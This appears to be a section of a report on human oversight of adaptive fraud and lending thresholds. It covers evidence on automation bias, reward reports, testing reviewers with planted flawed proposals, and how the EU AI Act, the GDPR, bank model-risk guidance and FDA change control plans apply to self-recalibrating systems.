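The best evidence for reviewing individual cases comes from a software fault. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, but some of the data behind the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

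Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The results supported the staff's decisions, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

Staff corrected overestimates less well. Reports with the highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with that label, including 57% of those that had it by mistake.

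De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that it helped that staff could still hear the allegation and look up the original records, where the information was correct. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new employees might not do as well. Most of the errors in the scores were small. A payment reviewer who faces a locked-in segment is in a weaker position, because the original records contain no recent approvals either.

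Most other evidence is less favourable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in several studies they were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap.

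Green argues that oversight can do harm even when reviewers try hard, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and shifts blame from senior managers to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before using it. His criticism concerns people who judge single decisions, so it doesn't show that they would be equally bad at judging a weekly threshold proposal, which none of these studies tested.

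The type of reviewer and task explains part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four of the others tested experts on tasks that matched their work. But the EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy fell significantly when software suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram.

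Experts may also miss a bias that no single case reveals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. According to a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), using the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so correcting the software did more than human oversight. The hotline staff could compare a score with the facts of one family, but discrimination usually shows only when someone compares many decisions, which is another reason to give reviewers results by segment.

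Explanations have mixed effects. In an experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, reports that explaining the software's fairness led to better results when people made the decision. Explaining a single recommendation can make it more persuasive, whereas a warning about the system's known biases gives the reviewer a reason to doubt it.

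### What the reviewer of a threshold change needs to see

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to use it, and intentions that fit the role. For a threshold change, the information condition is the hardest to meet, because a blocked payment has no outcome to observe. The table applies this condition to the proposal to lower the threshold from 9.1% to 7%.

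| What to show | In the example |
|---|---|
| Decisions that would change | 2,000 more blocked payments a month, half from each segment |
| Evidence | 1,000 outcomes with 12% fraud (95% interval 10% to 14%), with their ages and the number from any one card |
| Results by segment | 20% fraud in segment D and 4% in segment E |
| People affected | About 1,760 honest customers refused each month, 960 of them in segment E |
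| Loss if the estimate is wrong | $22,400 a month if fraud in both segments is really 4% |
| Cost of waiting a week | About $3,000 |
| How the processor will check afterwards | 100 random approvals a month from the newly blocked range |
| Expiry | 90 days, unless those approvals confirm the fraud |
| Past accuracy | How earlier proposals of this kind turned out |

The third and fourth rows show that a narrower change would be better, although the overall fraud rate alone would support the proposal. The form should therefore let the reviewer amend a proposal or ask for more evidence, as well as accept or refuse it.

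Refusing should be as easy as approving, so if a refusal requires a written justification, an approval should too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions they believed came from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

The order in which a reviewer sees information matters here, as it does for individual payments. The reviewer could see the evidence for segments D and E, choose a threshold for each, and only then see the software's proposal.

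### Keeping a record of changing goals

A reviewer also needs to know what the software is meant to achieve and why its designers chose that aim. Many organisations document a model once, in a "model card" that lists its recommended uses and measured performance. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that even a series of model cards is not enough for a system that keeps learning, because the cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would prove them wrong. The researchers propose a "reward report", which the organisation updates whenever the system or its designers' assumptions change.

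The format in Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, has six parts. For the illustrative processor, they could include the following:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the threshold software, and since when |
| Optimisation intent | Maximise profit, with $20 for a blocked good payment and $200 for an approved fraud. Known failure: good segments can stay blocked |
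| Institutional interface | Which customers, merchants and banks the system affects, and how they can challenge a block |
| Implementation | The features, the 60-day wait for outcomes and the propensity of each random approval |
| Evaluation | Results from random approvals, and what those can't measure |
| System maintenance | A quarterly review, an extra review if approvals in any segment fall by half, and a log of every change |

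The change log should also include the options that people rejected. If the processor considered raising the $20 by $30 to account for the customer's trouble and decided against it, a later reviewer can see that someone made this choice and reconsider it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) suggests that designers could also use such a document to gather users' comments and assess the system publicly over time.

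The worked examples of reward reports by Gilbert and colleagues include a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. They show that people can fill in the reports, but not that doing so improves decisions. A reward report is most likely to help if its update triggers are specific enough for software to check, such as the fall in approvals in the table.

### Testing the reviewers

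How often people agree with the software is a poor measure of how well they oversee it. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Suppose five in every 100 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects only those five agrees with the software 95% of the time, but so does one who rejects five at random and usually catches none of the errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether an overseer was biased without knowing the right answer.

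Randomly approved payments show what the right decision was for each payment. Once their outcomes are fully known, the processor can hide them and mix some of these payments into the reviewers' normal work. With 200 such payments, it can measure a 10% reviewer error rate to within about four percentage points. It can also use these payments for the earlier test of whether seeing the score sways reviewers.

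For threshold changes, the processor can plant bad proposals. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed them. The software should cancel a planted proposal automatically even if someone approves it. Useful flaws to plant include these:

- an average that hides a good segment
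- an apparent fall in fraud that comes from outcomes only 30 days old
- a fraud rate that rests on 40 payments
- a run of good outcomes that mostly come from one card
- an estimate of blocked fraud that is half its true size because the log has the wrong propensity.

A reviewer could catch every planted proposal by refusing everything, so the processor also has to count the sound proposals the reviewer refuses.

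The main difficulty is the small number of proposals. With one planted proposal a month, a committee that catches nine of 12 in a year could have a true detection rate from 43% to 95%. The processor can learn faster from an exercise with 30 flawed and 30 sound proposals based on old data. If the committee catches 24 of the 30 flawed ones, the range narrows to 61% to 92%. But people are more alert when they know they are taking a test and half the proposals are bad, so the processor also needs some live tests.

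*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI that is usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such judges useful help. One option is to add a second reviewer. If two people each catch 70% of bad proposals and work independently, together they will catch 91%. They will catch fewer if both see the same misleading average, or if the second knows that the first has already approved. The EDPS notes that having both judge at the same time, without seeing each other's answers, reduces their influence on each other.

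The processor should run these tests before it relies on human approval, and repeat them when the staff or the software changes. If a committee still misses half of the planted proposals after getting better evidence and more time, the processor should narrow the range in which the threshold can move.

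## Meeting legal and supervisory requirements

Some operators are legally required to apply the limits and reviews described so far. Each operator has to find out whether the rules cover its system, whether the system may keep learning in use, which changes need new approval, and who must be able to intervene. The answers depend mainly on what the system decides. The strictest part of the EU's AI Act does not cover the illustrative processor's threshold, but it could apply in full to a lender using the same algorithm.

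### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. The illustrative threshold would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception, because it doesn't estimate whether anyone can repay a debt.

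The exception for fraud detection matters more to lenders. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), it applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended use. A tool that spots forged payslips qualifies, even if the lender later uses its output in the credit assessment. A single model that predicts both fraud and default probably does not. The Commission issued the guidelines for consultation in May 2026, so details could still change.

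Public benefits have no such exception. The draft treats software that flags benefit applications for a fraud check as high-risk even when a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can delay or suspend the payment. The law firm William Fry notes that life and health insurance has no exception either. A pricing system for such insurance stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose.

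| System | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud threshold | Not high-risk under point 5(b) | Never, unless its purpose changes |
| Consumer loan approval | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Flagging benefit applications for fraud checks | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Life or health insurance pricing | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Choosing tax returns for administrative audits | Outside the law-enforcement category, according to the Act's preamble | Usually never |
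| Diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk because they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. But this exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. A threshold applied to a score of someone's financial behaviour will nearly always involve profiling.

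### The postponed dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force six days before the original start date. High-risk products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. No such standard yet specifies how much work on feedback loops is enough for a lender.

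A private operator whose system is in use before December 2027 is exempt from the duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The regulation doesn't explain what counts as a design change in a system that changes itself. Replacing a fixed threshold with a bandit is arguably a design change, but letting a threshold move within a range fixed beforehand arguably isn't. A lender that intends to rely on the exemption should document the algorithm and its permitted range before December 2027.

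Article 4a of the regulation already permits organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Its provisions for organisations that use high-risk systems, and for other AI systems, specifically mention cases in which outputs influence later inputs. A lender could rely on the article to check whether locked-in refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group. The lender must first establish that other data, including anonymous or synthetic data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

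### Learning in use

The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning. Article 15(4), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains. A lender therefore doesn't have to prove that its system has no feedback loop.

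The text does not specify which feedback loops it covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops as a cause of drift in a model's input data. Biased records from uneven attention easily fit this description. Lock-in probably does too, since a wrong refusal removes an outcome from the next training set. It is less clear that the duty covers applicants who change their behaviour in response to an accurate model, because the outputs may not be biased then.

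A lender could use a random holdout, results by segment and a log of the probability of each decision to show compliance. Random lending raises a separate legal problem, discussed below.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes systems that "continue to learn" as automatically adapting how they carry out functions. Software that recalibrates a loan threshold every night fits that description. A model that staff refit each month and release as a new version may not, even though the same feedback loop can develop. Staff-run retraining still has to meet the Act's general requirements for accuracy and data quality.

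Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. According to Recital 155 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. For lending and public benefits, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body.

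Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change in a learning system doesn't count as one if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the change then.

A plan that merely allows the software to "optimise the threshold" is too vague to assess. If the plan lets the software refuse applicants at a default risk anywhere from 7% to 11%, the lender can assess it and calculate in advance who would lose access to credit at each end of that range. If the threshold later needs to move to 13%, the lender has to consider whether that is a substantial modification.

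Staff can also recalibrate a system without triggering a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A lender whose staff recalibrate the system should therefore include the schedule and limits in the original documentation.

### What bank supervisors expect

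Bank supervisors treat the same problem as part of model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. For 15 years the main US text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that many compliance manuals still cite. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that the agencies also withdrew, including instructions from 1997 for examining credit-scoring models.

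The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI. It also excludes simple deterministic rules, so a cut-off that staff enter manually may not count as a model by itself. An algorithm that estimates the best cut-off from outcomes does count as a model, because it rests on statistical theory. A bank should therefore validate the threshold algorithm as well as the fraud score.

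Under the guidance, a bank considers recalibrating a model that performs worse than expected. The guidance has no specific provision for software that recalibrates itself, although the timing of validation should reflect how often and how much a model changes. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank adds controls, such as limits on use. An emergency threshold cut that expires on a set date would fit that approach well.

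The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but it does not address outcomes that the model's own decisions have hidden. A bank could carefully compare the two for approved payments and never notice a locked-in segment.

In the UK, the corresponding text is SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks. Canada's is Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions.

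| | United States | UK SS1/23 | Canada E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since 17 April 2026 | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Final, but takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements | Federally regulated banks and insurers |
| Bearing on models that recalibrate themselves | Validation should reflect the frequency and scope of changes | Stricter validation and monitoring for more important and complex models | A model's autonomy can raise its risk rating, which determines how strict the controls are |

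None of the three specifies how much a model can change automatically before a bank must validate it again, so the bank has to set that limit itself. Because small changes add up, the limit should be based on the distance from the last validated version, for example two percentage points in either direction.

The illustrative processor is not a bank, but it may face these expectations through its customers. The US guidance calls for banks to understand, validate and monitor the models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. According to KPMG (2026), the US agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI models, so more specific rules may follow.

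### Approving changes in advance

Medicine has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review any change to medical software that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

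The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The list should be short enough for the manufacturer to test every item.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
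3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The changes can be automatic or manual and can differ from one hospital to another. A version that misses its pass mark is not put into use.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could retrain it under an agreed plan to produce fewer false alarms while still detecting as many emergencies. But the manufacturer would need a new review before claiming that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because that is a different use.

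The EU rule follows the same logic, but its check is weaker. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas an EU lender assesses its own plan, and an authority may see that plan only if it opens an investigation.

### A plan for the payment threshold

The processor in the example is not legally required to write such a plan, but the FDA's format suits an adaptive threshold. The limits below come from the earlier examples.

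| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | The software may move the threshold between 4.2% and 14%, starting from 9.1% |
| Changes not covered | New features, a different learning algorithm, new values for the $20 and $200, or use of the score for lending |
| Data | Outcomes at least 120 days old, no more than five from any card, with the propensity of every random approval |
| Test before loosening to 14% | Approve a random 5% of payments between 9.1% and 14% for 60 days. Pass if no more than 33 of about 490 are fraudulent |
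| Tightening | Immediate, but expires after 90 days unless random approvals confirm the fraud |
| Loss limit | $50,000 a month for the loosening test, counting each approval as a $200 loss. Other random approvals have their own budget |
| Release | A named person approves any full loosening. The software keeps the last approved version ready to restore |
| Impact | Good customers blocked and frauds approved at 4.2%, 9.1% and 14%, by segment |

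It helps to settle numbers such as the pass mark of 33 frauds before the test, because staff who chose the pass mark after seeing 38 frauds might easily persuade themselves that 38 was low enough. With a pass mark of 33, the test would pass only about 4% of the time if the true fraud rate in the tested range were 9.1%, the rate at which approving and blocking cost the same. It would pass about 97% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

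The test approves about 245 payments a month, which uses $49,000 of the $50,000 limit. A full release would approve about 4,900 a month, or $980,000 at the same rate, so whoever approves it must set a new limit at the same time. The whole process takes about six months, counting 60 days of approvals and 120 days for the last outcomes to mature.

### Who must be able to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the role.

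A lender could comply by appointing a well-informed overseer who can freeze the lending threshold and overturn individual decisions. A person wouldn't have to approve every refusal or adjustment. Because the evidence on human oversight is mixed, the lender should also test whether the overseer would notice a problem.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The AI Act's exception for fraud detection does not affect this right. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention,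 give their side and contest the decision.

#### When a score is already a decision

An organisation that only supplies a score can still fall under Article 22. Many organisations assumed otherwise until December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's estimate of the probability that they would repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to agree to a contract.

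The court wanted to close a gap in which the lender alone would be responsible for the decision, even though only the agency knew how the score worked.

Suppose the processor in the example sold its scores to a lender, which refused every applicant above the recommended threshold. Calculating the score would then probably count as the decision, even if a clerk clicked the button to refuse each applicant. The ruling would be less likely to apply if the clerk weighed other evidence and often overrode the score.

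The EDPS describes the same pattern in policing. In Durham, England, officers had the final say on whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending. The EDPS recommends treating a system as automated by default when its operators rely heavily on its advice, though it does not offer this as a legal interpretation.

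It is uncertain whether Article 22 covers a blocked card payment, because the decision must have a significant effect on the customer. One refused payment for a cinema ticket is unlikely to qualify. Lock-in strengthens the argument that Article 22 applies, since a customer in a blocked segment may have every payment refused for months.

An adaptive threshold also makes decisions harder to explain, because a person refused on Monday with a risk of 10% might have been accepted on Thursday, after the threshold moved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This is another reason to log the threshold version with each decision. A Commission proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 of the GDPR, so operators should check its progress.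 The Digital Omnibus on AI does not change the GDPR's text.

### Where the rules are silent

None of these rules expressly covers random exploration in a live system. Article 15(4) gives a lender a reason to explore, because random approvals are one of the few ways to find out whether refusals are biased. It doesn't settle whether the lender may knowingly make a decision that contradicts its model's output.

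Article 60 of the AI Act, on testing high-risk systems in real conditions, comes closest to covering exploration. But it covers only testing before a system goes on the market or into service, so an exploration programme that runs for years after release doesn't fit. It also normally requires a way to reverse the system's decisions and the informed consent of the people involved, and requiring consent would bias a sample of applicants.

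The FDA's change control plans authorise updates to a device, but a manufacturer that wanted to withhold the device's warnings from randomly chosen patients would still have to follow the rules for clinical research. The US banking guidance recommends analysing outcomes but doesn't mention ways to obtain the outcomes that go unobserved when a bank refuses an application.

Other laws still apply, and they can restrict exploration in lending. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, allows a lender to grant credit only when its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A lender therefore can't use the simplest design, which is to approve a random share, such as 5%, of everyone it would refuse. It may have some room to explore if its own cut-off is stricter than the legal one. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage,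 so a lender that normally requires a 90% chance of repayment, for example, could approve some applicants at 80% to 90% if it can defend its finding that they are likely to repay.

For payments, the limits come mostly from sanctions law, money laundering rules and card networks. A processor must still block payments to people under sanctions and report suspected money laundering, so it has to exempt those cases from random approval. Card networks also penalise companies with too many disputes. Approving a random 5% of all 20,000 blocked payments, as in the exploration budget example, would add 600 frauds a month to the usual 4,900. The share of approved payments that prove fraudulent would rise from 0.50% to 0.56%. A processor close to a network's limit should discuss such a test with the network first.

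Exploration that burdens people needs a firmer legal basis than exploration that approves their payments. A public agency needs a legal power to investigate someone at random. When a company imposes random restrictions on merchants, those who are sole traders have rights under the GDPR, while limited companies do not.

An operator can't treat a supervisor's silence as approval, so it should keep a written justification for its exploration programme. It should state which decisions the results could change, why a less harmful test would not work, which cases are exempt, and who accepted the expected losses. By 2 August 2027, each EU country must have a regulatory sandbox running, where companies can try out new AI systems under supervision. A lender could use one to settle its exploration rules with the authorities, but only for a system it has not yet put into service.
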